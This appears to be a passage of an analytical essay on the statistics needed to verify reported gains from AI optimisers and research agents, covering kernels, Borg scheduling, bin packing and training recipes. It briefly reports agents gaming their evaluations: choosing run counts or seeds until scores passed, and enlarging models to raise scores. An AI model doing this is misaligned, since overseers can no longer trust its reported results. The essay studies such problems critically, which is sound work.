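If the 23% means that the kernel took 23% less time, the kernel's share of training time was about 4%. The 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which puts the share between about 3% and 8% on the first reading. Any share in that range is believable for a single kernel, so the two claims are at least consistent. With a share of 5%, even an infinitely fast kernel could not have shortened training by more than 5%.

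AlphaEvolve's other kernel sped up FlashAttention, a widely used attention method, by 32% in one configuration of a model that runs on GPUs. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised, so it could have introduced errors. DeepMind compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct. The AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator also compared outputs with those of the original operation, so the experts' review is the important addition. That review supports the kernel's correctness but not the 32% speedup.

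Both gains are plausible. A 23% increase in speed is possible if the old kernel ran at less than 81% of the chip's limit, and a 32% increase if it ran at less than 76%. Google's engineers can check whether it did from the running times in milliseconds, but outsiders cannot tell from the percentages alone.

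## Simulation and production measurement: data-centre scheduling

The effect of a scheduling rule appears only when thousands of jobs compete for the same machines, so measuring it requires a data centre or a simulator of one, whereas a programmer can time a kernel on a single chip. Google used both a simulator and its own data centres before reporting that AlphaEvolve's rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

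### How the rule scores a machine

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each waiting job to a machine. A machine with no free memory cannot take another job, even if it has eight idle CPUs. Those CPUs are stranded resources, and better job placement can recover some of them without new hardware.

AlphaEvolve's search started from the rule that Google was already using. The new rule scores every machine that has room for the job. Let c be the fraction of the machine's free CPUs that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The score is

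−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Free before the job | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 10 CPUs, 10 GB |
| c and m | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Score | −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3 | −(0.2 + 0.8 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25 |
| Free after the job | 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 8 CPUs, 2 GB |

The rule scores A higher. On B, the job would leave eight CPUs with only 2 GB between them, and most of those CPUs would probably stay idle. The terms m/c + c/m penalise this kind of mismatch, because they add up to 2 when the job uses equal fractions of both resources and to more when the fractions differ. The terms c + m favour emptier machines, so one with 40 CPUs and 160 GB free would score −2.1, higher than both A and B.

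Whether A was the better choice depends on the jobs that come next. If the next job needs 8 CPUs and 8 GB, it fits on B, but only because the first job went to A. If it needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB, it fits on neither machine, though it would have fitted on A if the first job had gone to B. If every later job is identical to the first, two more will fit whichever machine the first one took.

A reader can therefore calculate every score exactly but still cannot derive the 0.7%. That figure depends on which jobs arrive, which machines Google owns and how the old rule would have placed the same jobs. It also depends on the rest of Borg, which weighs other objectives alongside this score.

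### From the simulator to the fleet

During the search, a simulator tested each candidate on historical snapshots of Google's workloads and machines. A simulator can run the old and new rules on exactly the same jobs, so a change in workload cannot explain a difference in their results. But the search kept the new rule because it did well on those snapshots, so its results there may reflect selection bias. The risk looks small for this rule, since its four terms all have a coefficient of 1 and it has no tuned constants that could fit particular snapshots.

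DeepMind's test on recent workloads not used in the search removes this bias and shows that the rule is not limited to an outdated mix of jobs. It does not test the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator's estimates of how long jobs stay on a machine are wrong, for example, both sets of results contain the same error.

Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout to the whole fleet confirmed the simulator's results. On real machines, however, only one rule can place each job, so measuring the gain requires an estimate of how many resources the old rule would have stranded.

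The simulation and the rollout have different weaknesses, and that makes the evidence stronger than either would be alone. For the whole gain to be illusory, the simulator would have to be wrong and Google's workload would have to change at the right time to hide the error. A real gain is much more likely, but its size is less certain. Besides the time span and the margin of error, Novikov and colleagues leave out:

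- the method for estimating what the old rule would have stranded;
- how a single percentage combines CPUs and memory;
- the gain that the simulator predicted, without which a reader can't tell how closely the measurements confirmed it;
- the old rule, without which outsiders can't repeat the comparison even on their own jobs.

### Separating the rule from the workload

The simplest design compares the fleet before and after the scheduler change. Suppose 10% of resources are stranded in January and 9% in February, after the change. Some of the improvement may have happened because February's jobs fitted together better. Measuring more machines does not solve this problem, because the difference in workload affects all of them.

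A staggered rollout solves this by switching some clusters of machines earlier than others. Here are some invented figures for the share of stranded resources:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the clusters | 10.0% (old rule) | 9.0% (new rule) | 9.4% (new rule) |
| Second half | 10.0% (old rule) | 9.7% (old rule) | 9.4% (new rule) |

In February the share falls by 1.0 points in the first half, which uses the new rule, and by 0.3 points in the second half, which still uses the old one. The difference of 0.7 points is the estimated effect of the new rule. In March the second half switches to the new rule and its share falls by 0.3 points, while the first half's share rises by 0.4 points, so the estimated effect is again 0.7 points.

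This calculation assumes that the two halves would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If engineers start with the clusters that have the most stranded resources, the assumption probably fails, because an unusually bad month tends to precede a more normal one. Choosing the first clusters at random prevents this and also makes it possible to calculate an error range. With 100 clusters whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two random halves has a standard error of

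√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points.

An estimate of 0.7 would then have a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1.

Randomising whole clusters is better than randomising individual jobs, because a job placed by one rule changes the free space available to the other rule. Even clusters can affect each other if a job that doesn't fit in one moves to another. Google may well have run such a comparison, since companies often introduce infrastructure changes in stages for safety. A sentence or two about it would have made the 0.7% much easier to assess.

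### Google's later figures

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues described the uses of AlphaEvolve over the previous year. They reported that it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months, but gave no figure for the improvement. They also did not update the 0.7% or add an error range to it.

Spanner, Google's database, saves new data in batches and later merges them, so it writes the same data several times. AlphaEvolve changed the merging rules and cut the ratio of data written to data submitted by 20%. Google can count both quantities directly, so this ratio is easier to measure than stranded resources. It still depends on what customers store. The account does not mention that merging less often can slow down reading.

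One customer, the logistics company FM Logistic, reports a 10.4% improvement in routing efficiency that saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the 10.4% is a reduction in distance, the original routes totalled about 144,000 kilometres a year, or roughly 400 a day, so the result seems to cover a small operation.

### FunSearch's packing rules on new items

Borg's task is a form of bin packing in which each item has two sizes, CPU and memory. FunSearch's rules are for the ordinary version, in which items have a single size and arrive one at a time. The code is public, so anyone can run the rules. The usual baseline is Best-Fit, which puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

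One FunSearch rule is designed for bins that hold 150 and items of size 20 to 100, all equally likely. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the rule's long list of conditions does. If the item would leave at most 7 units free in some bin, the rule chooses one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it chooses the first bin, possibly an empty one, that would still have more than 21 units free.

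Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 75 units free and another has 100. Best-Fit uses the first bin and leaves 15 units, which is too little for any later item because the smallest has size 20. FunSearch's rule uses the second bin, where the remaining 40 units can still hold a later item, and saves the first for an item of size 68 to 75.

Saving space helps only if enough items follow. With 500 items, the rule used 2.0% fewer bins than Best-Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items it used more.

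FunSearch's other rule is for sizes that follow a particular Weibull distribution, roughly a bell curve centred on 40, and bins that hold 100. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested both rules on the distributions they came from. The percentages show how many more bins each rule used than a simple lower bound, the total size of the items divided by the capacity of a bin:

| Items | Best-Fit | FunSearch's rule |
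|---|---|---|
| 120 items, uniform sizes | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items, uniform sizes | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 1,000 items, Weibull sizes | 4.63% | 3.66% |
| 5,000 items, Weibull sizes | 4.14% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 items, Weibull sizes | 4.00% | 0.37% |

The gains held on new items from the same distributions and grew with the number of items. They mostly disappeared when Sim and colleagues tested the rules on 6,064 packing problems from 12 other datasets. Best-Fit performed best, using 5.85% more bins than the lower bound on average, and the uniform rule came second. The Weibull rule came last on every dataset, including one whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution with different parameters, and used 113.21% more bins than the lower bound on average.

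The uniform rule probably survived because its thresholds, 7 and 21, are fixed. Few items leave a gap that small in a bin that holds 10,000, so the rule almost always takes the first bin with room. That makes it nearly the same as First-Fit, another standard rule that works reasonably well on most data.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the rules by tuning their constants on five new packing problems drawn from the original distributions. The tuned uniform rule did worse than the original on all four uniform datasets, and on three of them it was no better than Best-Fit. Five problems may have been too few for tuning.

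FunSearch's rules also had an advantage over their baseline, Best-Fit, because the search could adapt them to a known distribution, while Best-Fit uses no information about future items. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier work on these two distributions, so FunSearch had no specialist rule to beat. They then wrote one with two thresholds. It follows Best-Fit if that would leave less space in the bin than the first threshold, and otherwise puts the item in a bin that would have more space left than the second.

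With the best thresholds for each distribution, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's uniform rule and 0.12% fewer than its Weibull rule. Part of the 0.12% difference could be selection bias from choosing the thresholds. The code is public and all of Herrmann and Pallez's experiments run on a laptop within minutes, so a reader can check for this bias with new random items. Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing Best-Fit could be beaten may have helped them find a better rule.

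They also dispute the claim that FunSearch's programs are easy to interpret. The Weibull rule is only a few lines long, but each bin's score depends partly on the score of the bin before it. They understood its behaviour only after running experiments, as they would with a neural network. Novikov and colleagues cited interpretability as one reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning for Borg. AlphaEvolve's formula is easier to follow than the Weibull rule, but an engineer would still need a simulator to predict how it behaves on a new mix of jobs.

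### Simulators that outsiders can run

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used the open-source optimiser OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems, spending at most about $20 on each search. They argue such problems suit AI optimisers because a simulator can verify candidates reliably. A simulator reliably computes its own score, but that score predicts performance on real machines only as well as the simulator imitates them. Their simulator for database transactions assumes every operation takes the same time, and the one for distributing work among GPUs has 168 lines of code. Cheng and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend moving in stages from simple cost models to the real system.

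In the most detailed case, a job has to finish by a deadline and can run on spot instances, cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less but can be withdrawn at any time. The best published method tracks whether the job is on schedule and takes any available spot instance when it falls behind. This can waste time because every switch has a setup delay. OpenEvolve's program checks how stable spot instances have been recently and sometimes waits for a better one. It increased the savings by 7% on average and by up to 16.7% on individual workloads, without missing a deadline.

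The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, but the 7% is an average over all of them, including that 30%. Some overfitting could therefore be hidden in the figure. If the 7% is a plain average, the other results limit how much. Even if every workload in the search had improved by the maximum of 16.7%, the rest must have improved by at least

(7 − 0.3 × 16.7) / 0.7 = 2.8%

on average. A gain on new workloads of the same kind is therefore likely, though it may be smaller than 7%. When Cheng and colleagues let the search see only one pattern of spot availability, the resulting programs did worse on other patterns.

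In two of the other cases, the results depend heavily on the baseline. Some language models consist of many "experts" spread over several GPUs, and a program has to redistribute them when the load changes. The publicly available program took about 540 milliseconds to do this, an unpublished one from an AI company took 19.6, and OpenEvolve's took 3.7 and balanced the load equally well. OpenEvolve's program was therefore 146 times as fast as the public one and about 5 times as fast as the unpublished one, but outsiders can repeat only the comparison with the public one. The paper's summary table gives a third figure, a twofold speed-up.

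OpenEvolve found no better way to order database transactions than the best published method under that method's original restrictions. It did rediscover the method from a random starting point, possibly because the language models had seen it in training. With the restrictions removed, OpenEvolve's program produced schedules that took 34% less time to execute. But the published method has to work quickly and without knowing every operation in advance. The new program can try each of 500 transactions in 500 positions, and the reported time excludes that work. The 34% reduction is useful for databases that can plan whole batches ahead, but it doesn't show that the published method was inefficient at its own task.

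A simulated score can diverge from the goal, as it did in a case involving teams of language-model agents. The evaluator counted failures in the agents' teamwork, including failures to verify their work. Two searches produced teams that completed 47% and 53% of a set of programming tasks, up from 40%. A third search, which was allowed to change which agents were on the team, removed the agent responsible for verification. This eliminated verification failures, but the completion rate fell to 30%.

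### Repeating the searches

The October results came from different students using different settings. Two months later, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran a more systematic comparison of three optimisers on ten problems, with three runs for each combination of optimiser and language model. These are some of the averages with GPT-5, with the spread over the three runs:

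| Problem | Human method | OpenEvolve | GEPA | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot instances, one region (cost) | 101.7 | 112.7 ± 4.2 | 99.1 ± 1.5 | 107.2 ± 1.7 |
| Spot instances, several regions (cost) | 92.3 | 81.5 ± 0.1 | 79.5 ± 1.5 | 79.8 ± 0.7 |
| Data transfer between clouds (cost) | 626 | 927 ± 171 | 690 ± 74 | 955 ± 125 |
| Placing models on GPUs (score) | 21.9 | 26.2 ± 0.0 | 26.2 ± 0.1 | 26.3 ± 0.0 |
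| Teams of agents (score) | 0.38 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.00 | 0.27 ± 0.11 |

The gains in placing models on GPUs were large and nearly the same in every run. The multi-region gain also persisted, at 12% to 14%, although the October paper had reported 26% against its own baseline. For data transfer, where OpenEvolve had matched the human method in October, all three optimisers produced more expensive plans on average. Results also varied widely between runs, so publishing only the best run could introduce selection bias.

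On the single-region problem, OpenEvolve's average cost was 11% higher than the human method's. GEPA did best, reducing the cost by 5.9% compared with the human method when it used Gemini 3. In October, GEPA had improved on a simple starting rule by only 4%. The two papers used different language models and settings, so this reversal is weak evidence of which optimiser is better in general.

Cheng and colleagues also limited each run to 100 steps, whereas the October search had 400 and found its best program at step 389. The December averages therefore show that a shorter search often fails to find a program as good, but they do not refute the October program's 7% gain. Anyone who has that program can test it in the published simulator on newly recorded spot availability, without repeating the search.

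## Training recipes: comparing noisy training runs

A training recipe is the full set of choices that turns data into a model: the architecture, the mixture of training data, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters), and the schedule for how fast and how long to train. AI systems now search for better recipes much as they search for faster kernels, but a recipe's score is the loss of a finished model, so every evaluation requires training one.

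A training recipe's loss can't be determined just by reading its code. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), the model Kimi K3 tried to improve Muon, an update rule that rescales each weight update so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions. With Muon's usual settings, the strengths ranged from 0.68 to 1.13 (the ideal is 1). Kimi K3 found settings that kept them between 0.999 and 1.001 in high-precision arithmetic. When it trained a language model with these settings, the loss was 3.2890, slightly worse than the 3.2868 obtained with the usual settings.

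Even that result is inconclusive, because two runs of the same recipe also end with different losses. Apart from noise, a search that repeatedly evaluates on the same validation data can overfit it, the baseline may be poorly tuned, and a gain on a small model may vanish on a larger one or in a longer run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Seed noise is the variation in a training run's result that comes only from the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Let σ be its standard deviation, and suppose a new recipe lowers the average loss by δ. If a team trains each recipe n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

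σ√(2/n).

A test at the usual 5% level calls the difference real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

| True improvement | Runs needed per recipe | Chance that one run of each favours the better recipe |
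|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4 | 92% |
| σ | 16 | 76% |
| σ/2 | 63 | 64% |
| σ/4 | 252 | 57% |

These figures apply when σ is known. If the team has to estimate σ from the same runs, it needs about one more run per recipe.

The last column applies to an agent that trains each version once and keeps whichever scores better. It would keep a useless change half the time and discard a change that improves the score by half a standard deviation 36% of the time. Repeating every run 63 times usually takes too much compute, but an agent can test many ideas using little compute on each and repeat only the promising ones.

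Using the same seed for both recipes can also help. If a seed raises both losses by the same amount, its effect cancels when the agent subtracts them. The remaining noise is the variation between repeated runs on one seed, which occurs because GPUs add numbers in varying order. If that noise is a third of σ, detecting an improvement of σ takes about two pairs of runs instead of 16. The reduction depends on how similar the recipes are. If a change adds new parameters, the same seed may give the two models quite different starting points. A gain on one shared seed may also fail to appear on others.

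Competitions have started to include such requirements in their rules. In a contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, OpenAI requires a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. The rule exempts changes that make the code faster without altering the machine learning. Measuring these speedups involves the same problems as timing any other kernel, but the changes shouldn't affect how well the model learns.

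### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved and discards it otherwise. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they cut its training time by 11%. (At five minutes each, 700 runs would take 58 hours, so some must have run in parallel or stopped early.)

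How many changes would such a loop keep if none of them did anything? Assume it compares each new score with the best one so far. The first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the baseline's single run. The second has to be the best of three scores, which has a chance of 1/3, and so on. Over 700 useless changes the expected number kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1.

Twenty is clearly more than six, but fewer than 14 of the changes may be real. After each real improvement, the best score comes from a single run of the better recipe, so useless changes again have a good chance of beating it. A loop with a few large improvements can therefore keep many more than six useless changes.

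The test on the larger model is better evidence. It appears in the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models. The leaderboard records how long eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 evaluations. The agent had worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy tested the result on a 24-layer one. The training time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, which is the 11% reduction.

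Karpathy ran the old recipe seven times and got these scores, where GPT-2 has 0.2565:

0.2537, 0.2584, 0.2549, 0.2568, 0.2573, 0.2677, 0.2512.

The old recipe's seven runs averaged 0.2571, with a standard deviation of 0.0052 and a standard error of 0.0020. That average is only a third of a standard error above GPT-2's score. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2, and without the best run the average would have too. The new recipe averaged 0.2690 over five runs, despite training for less time. If its noise is similar, that average is about five standard errors above GPT-2 and almost four above the old recipe.

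Judged by this score alone, Karpathy could have shortened the training further. He stopped because validation loss, a smoother measure, was only slightly better than before (0.71808 compared with 0.71854). The comparison behind the 11% is therefore fairly conservative. Using fewer tokens cut the training time by about 8%, assuming the model's size did not change, and the rest of the reduction came from processing each token faster.

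These runs establish that the 20 changes work as a package, but not which of them matter. The runs also all use the same data order, which Karpathy calls unlucky because other random orders gave better scores. The standard errors above cover randomness from the hardware but not from the data order.

In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy reported that a second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a similar public project. The record before the first round had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, mainly by switching to a dataset that a user had suggested. That was a larger reduction than both rounds of autoresearch achieved together.

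According to Kahn, some critics said Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, the older practice of tuning models by automated trial and error. Karpathy replied that an agent that can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments is far more powerful. Saponati (2026, *research loops and self-improvement*) compared three agents with a program that picked settings at random, giving each ten attempts. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark did better than random choice, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, so the answer to the critics seems to depend on the agent.

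Saponati then replaced the evaluator with one that returned a fixed number plus random noise, whatever the agent did. A loop of 50 experiments would still keep three or four changes, by the sum above. Some agents mentioned noise, but none realised that the evaluator was broken. GPT-5.5 noticed that random factors affected the score and then tried different seeds, which directly selects for lucky scores.

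### Agents that measured the noise themselves

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran the largest public test of agents on this kind of work, with 153 runs of 18 models. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs for up to several days and no internet access. It had to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible, mainly by changing the update rule and the schedule. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by humans was 2,600 steps.

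A new record required eight training runs on fixed seeds, with an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect says that a recipe has about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck. The margin of 0.00141 below 3.28 would then be 3.1 standard errors, which implies seed noise of about 0.0013 per run. Kimi K3's modified Muon had a loss 0.0021 higher than the unmodified version. If that comparison used one run of each version on different seeds, the difference is only 1.2 times its standard error.

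The one-in-a-thousand error rate applies to a single attempt. An agent that submitted 100 recipes, each with a true loss of exactly 3.28, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record. A worse problem arises if an agent can keep adding runs until the average drops below the threshold, because it will then pass far more often than the stated error rate. Fixing the number of runs and the seeds prevents this. In earlier experiments, some agents had exploited their freedom to choose the number of runs.

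Prime Intellect gave the agents a figure for the seed noise that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a run on the same seed changes the loss much less than switching seeds does, and several agents redesigned their tests to use shared seeds.

Runs in which the model measured the noise are concentrated among the best results. Measuring it may not have caused the success, since stronger models probably do many other things better too, but the traces suggest how it could have helped. Almost every model came up with similar ideas, but weaker ones dropped an idea after a single seed or mistook their own bugs for failures of the idea. Stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds and ran eight only when it seemed worthwhile. They also retested rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude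 Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

| Model | Best verified result | Share of the gap to the human claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12% |

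Comparisons between the agents are also noisy. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, which implies a standard deviation of about 48 steps if the results are normally distributed. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one. Picking the best of three runs at 24 hours lowers the expected number of steps by about 41. The 24-step difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore very weak evidence that one is better than the other. Fable's 194-step lead over Opus 5 is much stronger evidence, and Fable also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same time or the same number of experiments.

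The baseline also depends on the rule for accepting a result and on when the comparison is made. The public leaderboard had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. The human claim of 2,600 steps was still awaiting acceptance. In an earlier Prime Intellect study, Claude Opus set a record of 2,930 steps when the human baseline was 2,990, a result that would have looked unremarkable a few months later.

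### Ten benchmarks for both the search and the result

The AI company Hugging Face gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of 11,000 GPU hours to find a better data mixture for a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Claude could change only the training data. It completed 19 experiments, each taking about 38 hours on eight GPUs. Its best mixture raised the model's average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%.

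The baseline was strong, since Hugging Face had used more than 200,000 GPU hours to develop and compare datasets and had found no better mixture. But the agent trained a model on each new mixture only once, so the experiment doesn't directly estimate seed noise.

The agent studied how much scores varied within a run. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation between late checkpoints was 0.059, on a scale where the baseline scores 1. The uncertainty from the choice of questions was only 0.011, so adding questions would barely reduce the noise. On four of the ten benchmarks, scores varied about as much across seven mixtures as across checkpoints of a single mixture. The agent therefore averaged the last three checkpoints. This reduces the variation within a run, but all three checkpoints come from the same seed, so averaging them would not remove that seed's effect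 on the scores.

A rough calculation suggests that luck does not explain all of the 6.8% gain. The agent's notes imply a noise level of about 0.8% for its averaged score. The 6.8% comes from single checkpoints, where the noise might be √3 times as large, or 1.4%. The best of 19 equally good mixtures would then look about 2.6% better than average by chance. Seed noise could add to that, but it would have to be large to explain the rest. The winning mixture also beat the baseline on all ten benchmarks.

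It is much less clear which of the 19 mixtures is best. Mixture 11 ranks first by the agent's averaged score, and mixture 5 by Hugging Face's average at a single checkpoint.

Grading errors also lowered some scores. The ScienceQA grader accepted "B" and "B. Explanation", but rejected a B followed by a blank line and an explanation. The agent ran several experiments with different training data to try to raise the scores before it read the grading code. Correcting the grading moved mixture 5 from 4.6 points below the baseline to 1.6 points above it.

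A larger concern is that the ten benchmarks both guided the search and measured its success. Hugging Face removed training samples whose images closely matched benchmark images, but didn't check for matching text. Even without copied samples, an agent can fit the training data to a benchmark. Opus 5 read all 2,114 questions of one benchmark that was supposed to test perception and found that 83.5% were about recognising particular people, places, artworks or text. It then designed a mixture with about half as much general question-answering and captioning data. That change is sensible for scoring well on these ten benchmarks, but it might make the model worse at understanding images.

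Checking this would take little compute because the models are already trained. Hugging Face could test the winning model and the baseline on benchmarks not used in the search.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the optimiser OpenEvolve feedback from two of a task's three settings and kept the third hidden. Scores on the visible settings held steady or improved, while scores on the hidden setting fell. A method that trained the language model itself on the feedback had the same problem.

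### Lion and the tuning of baselines

Lion is an update rule that Google researchers found in 2023 by automated program search. Chen and colleagues described it in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Their search evolved short programs on small training tasks, and they then tested promising ones on larger tasks and simplified them. For each parameter w, Lion stores a running average m of past gradients. If g is the latest gradient, the rule is

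w ← w − η × (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw), and then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here η is the learning rate, and λ pulls the parameters towards zero. The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from the λ term, every parameter moves by the same distance, η. The standard rule, AdamW, also stores a running average of squared gradients and uses it to scale each step.

These formulas show that Lion stores one number per parameter, while AdamW stores two. The quality of the resulting models has to be measured. Chen and colleagues reported accuracy gains of up to 2% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and up to five times less computing for pre-training on a larger image collection. For language models, they claimed results similar to or better than Adam's.

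Such comparisons depend heavily on the learning rate. Lion takes larger steps than AdamW at the same learning rate, so it needs a smaller rate. Using the best rate for one optimizer on both will make the other look bad. A search that tries thousands of variations on a new rule but leaves the old one at its default settings has the same bias. Its reported gain includes any improvement that a few hours of tuning could have given the baseline.

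Earlier papers had claimed that various new optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang carefully tuned ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and on several amounts of data. Many of the speed-ups were smaller than claimed. The best optimizers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Lion performed about as well as AdamW.

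On language models, Lion still saved memory but did not train much faster. Wen and colleagues did not test Lion on images, so their findings don't refute the earlier image results. They are also consistent with the original paper's cautious wording on language models.

They also found that the ranking of two rules can reverse during training, because the learning rate falls towards the end. Anyone who compares them halfway through may therefore choose the worse one, as may an agent that stops unpromising runs early to save money.

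### Gains that depend on scale

A recipe that saves a fixed 200 steps at the start of training cuts a 1,000-step run by 20% and a 100,000-step run by 0.2%. Five-minute experiments favour this kind of gain. Karpathy, quoted by Kahn, expects laboratories to let agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". That works only if ideas rank in the same order on small models as on large ones.

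Settings tuned on a small model sometimes don't suit a larger one. Nanochat originally processed about 0.5 million tokens per step, which Karpathy had tuned on a 12-layer model. When he tested a 26-layer model, a million worked better, so he added a rule that adjusts the number to the model's size. In this case only one setting was out of date, which is easy to fix once somebody looks for it.

The right data mixture can change with the length of training. Two of Hugging Face's experiments used the same sources in the same proportions. One had more than 8.3 million distinct examples and scored 4.9% above the baseline on the agent's measure. The other repeated a list of 3 million about 3.7 times and scored 3.6% above the baseline, so the agent concluded that the number of distinct examples hardly mattered. With ten times as much training, the shorter list would repeat about 37 times, and Hugging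 Face itself acknowledges that the conclusion might well not hold.

MLS-Bench is designed to test whether agents can find methods that generalise. In each of its 140 tasks, the agent must improve one component of a machine-learning system. Each task has at least three human methods as baselines and at least three test settings. The final score is a geometric mean across the settings, so excelling in one cannot make up for failing in another. The evaluator rejects models with too many parameters, because without this limit agents raised their scores by making the model bigger.

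The benchmark gives only indirect evidence about how methods perform at full scale. Running every task at full size would cost too much, so Lyu and colleagues shrank some of them, provided that the smaller versions still ranked the human methods in their published order. This filter is sensible, but a small test that ranks known methods correctly can still overrate a new one, especially if an agent has adapted the new method to that test.

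On average, the best human methods scored 42.6, Claude Opus 4.6 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Agents sometimes beat the human methods. On tasks about optimisation and theory, for example, Opus averaged 50.1 and the human methods 41.3. These averages may already be out of date, because the models are older than the best ones in Prime Intellect's study, where results varied enormously between models.

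In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues gave agents five language-model tasks. Instead of training the full 345-million-parameter model three times, an agent could exchange two of those runs for tests on smaller models, the smallest with 51 million parameters. With the same number of tokens per run, two full runs use about as much compute as 13 of the smallest tests. Final scores mostly fell, and only GPT-5.4 improved. The small-model results may have been a poor guide to the full model, or the agents may have chosen their tests badly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a problem for a search that relies on small models.

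The strongest evidence that a recipe scales is that other people use it in large models. METR (2026) examined the public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible, in which 77 successive records cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Muon, a human invention, came out of this competition, and the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. Four later records are credited to AI agents along with a human. METR rates the ideas in these four as relatively shallow, but adds that many recent human records look similar and that four cases are too few for a comparison.

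METR also points out that the list of records includes only ideas that worked and omits the number of failures and the computing time the agents used. The agents may also have seen related ideas in their training data. This makes it hard to judge how good the agents are at finding such ideas, though it doesn't make any record time wrong.

### Laboratories' own figures

Anthropic has reported that one of its models achieved a 52-fold speed-up on a task of optimising training code. Prime Intellect describes Anthropic's automated research test as optimising a model on a CPU node, a much smaller setting than the GPU clusters that train commercial models. Seed noise cannot explain a speed-up that large, but a slow starting program can explain much of it. In total, the public competition has produced a 31-fold speed-up, with 36 contributors over almost two years. The tasks and hardware differ,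 so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but the larger one suggests that Anthropic's original code left a lot of room for improvement.

To confirm such a figure, an outsider would need the original code, the model's version of it, and the rule for deciding that both train equally good models. The check would then cost fairly little, since the task runs on CPUs. Readers can use the number alone to compare successive Anthropic models on this task, if the task and the rules have not changed. It does not measure how much faster Anthropic can train its next model.

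Claims about full-size models are harder to confirm, even for the laboratory that trains the models. Google's reported 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from a faster kernel, so engineers can estimate it from running times without training Gemini twice. Confirming that a new data mixture or update rule produced a better Gemini would require a second full training run as a baseline, and 16 runs of each recipe if the gain were one standard deviation of seed noise. Laboratories therefore have to extrapolate from smaller models, which they can train repeatedly.

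Outsiders can check the small public results more fully. Prime Intellect has released its agents' traces, its test code and a record of every run. The code and commands behind Karpathy's 11% result are public too. Repeating his seven runs of the old recipe and five of the new one would take about 23 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

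## Independent re-examination: the dispute over AI chip placement

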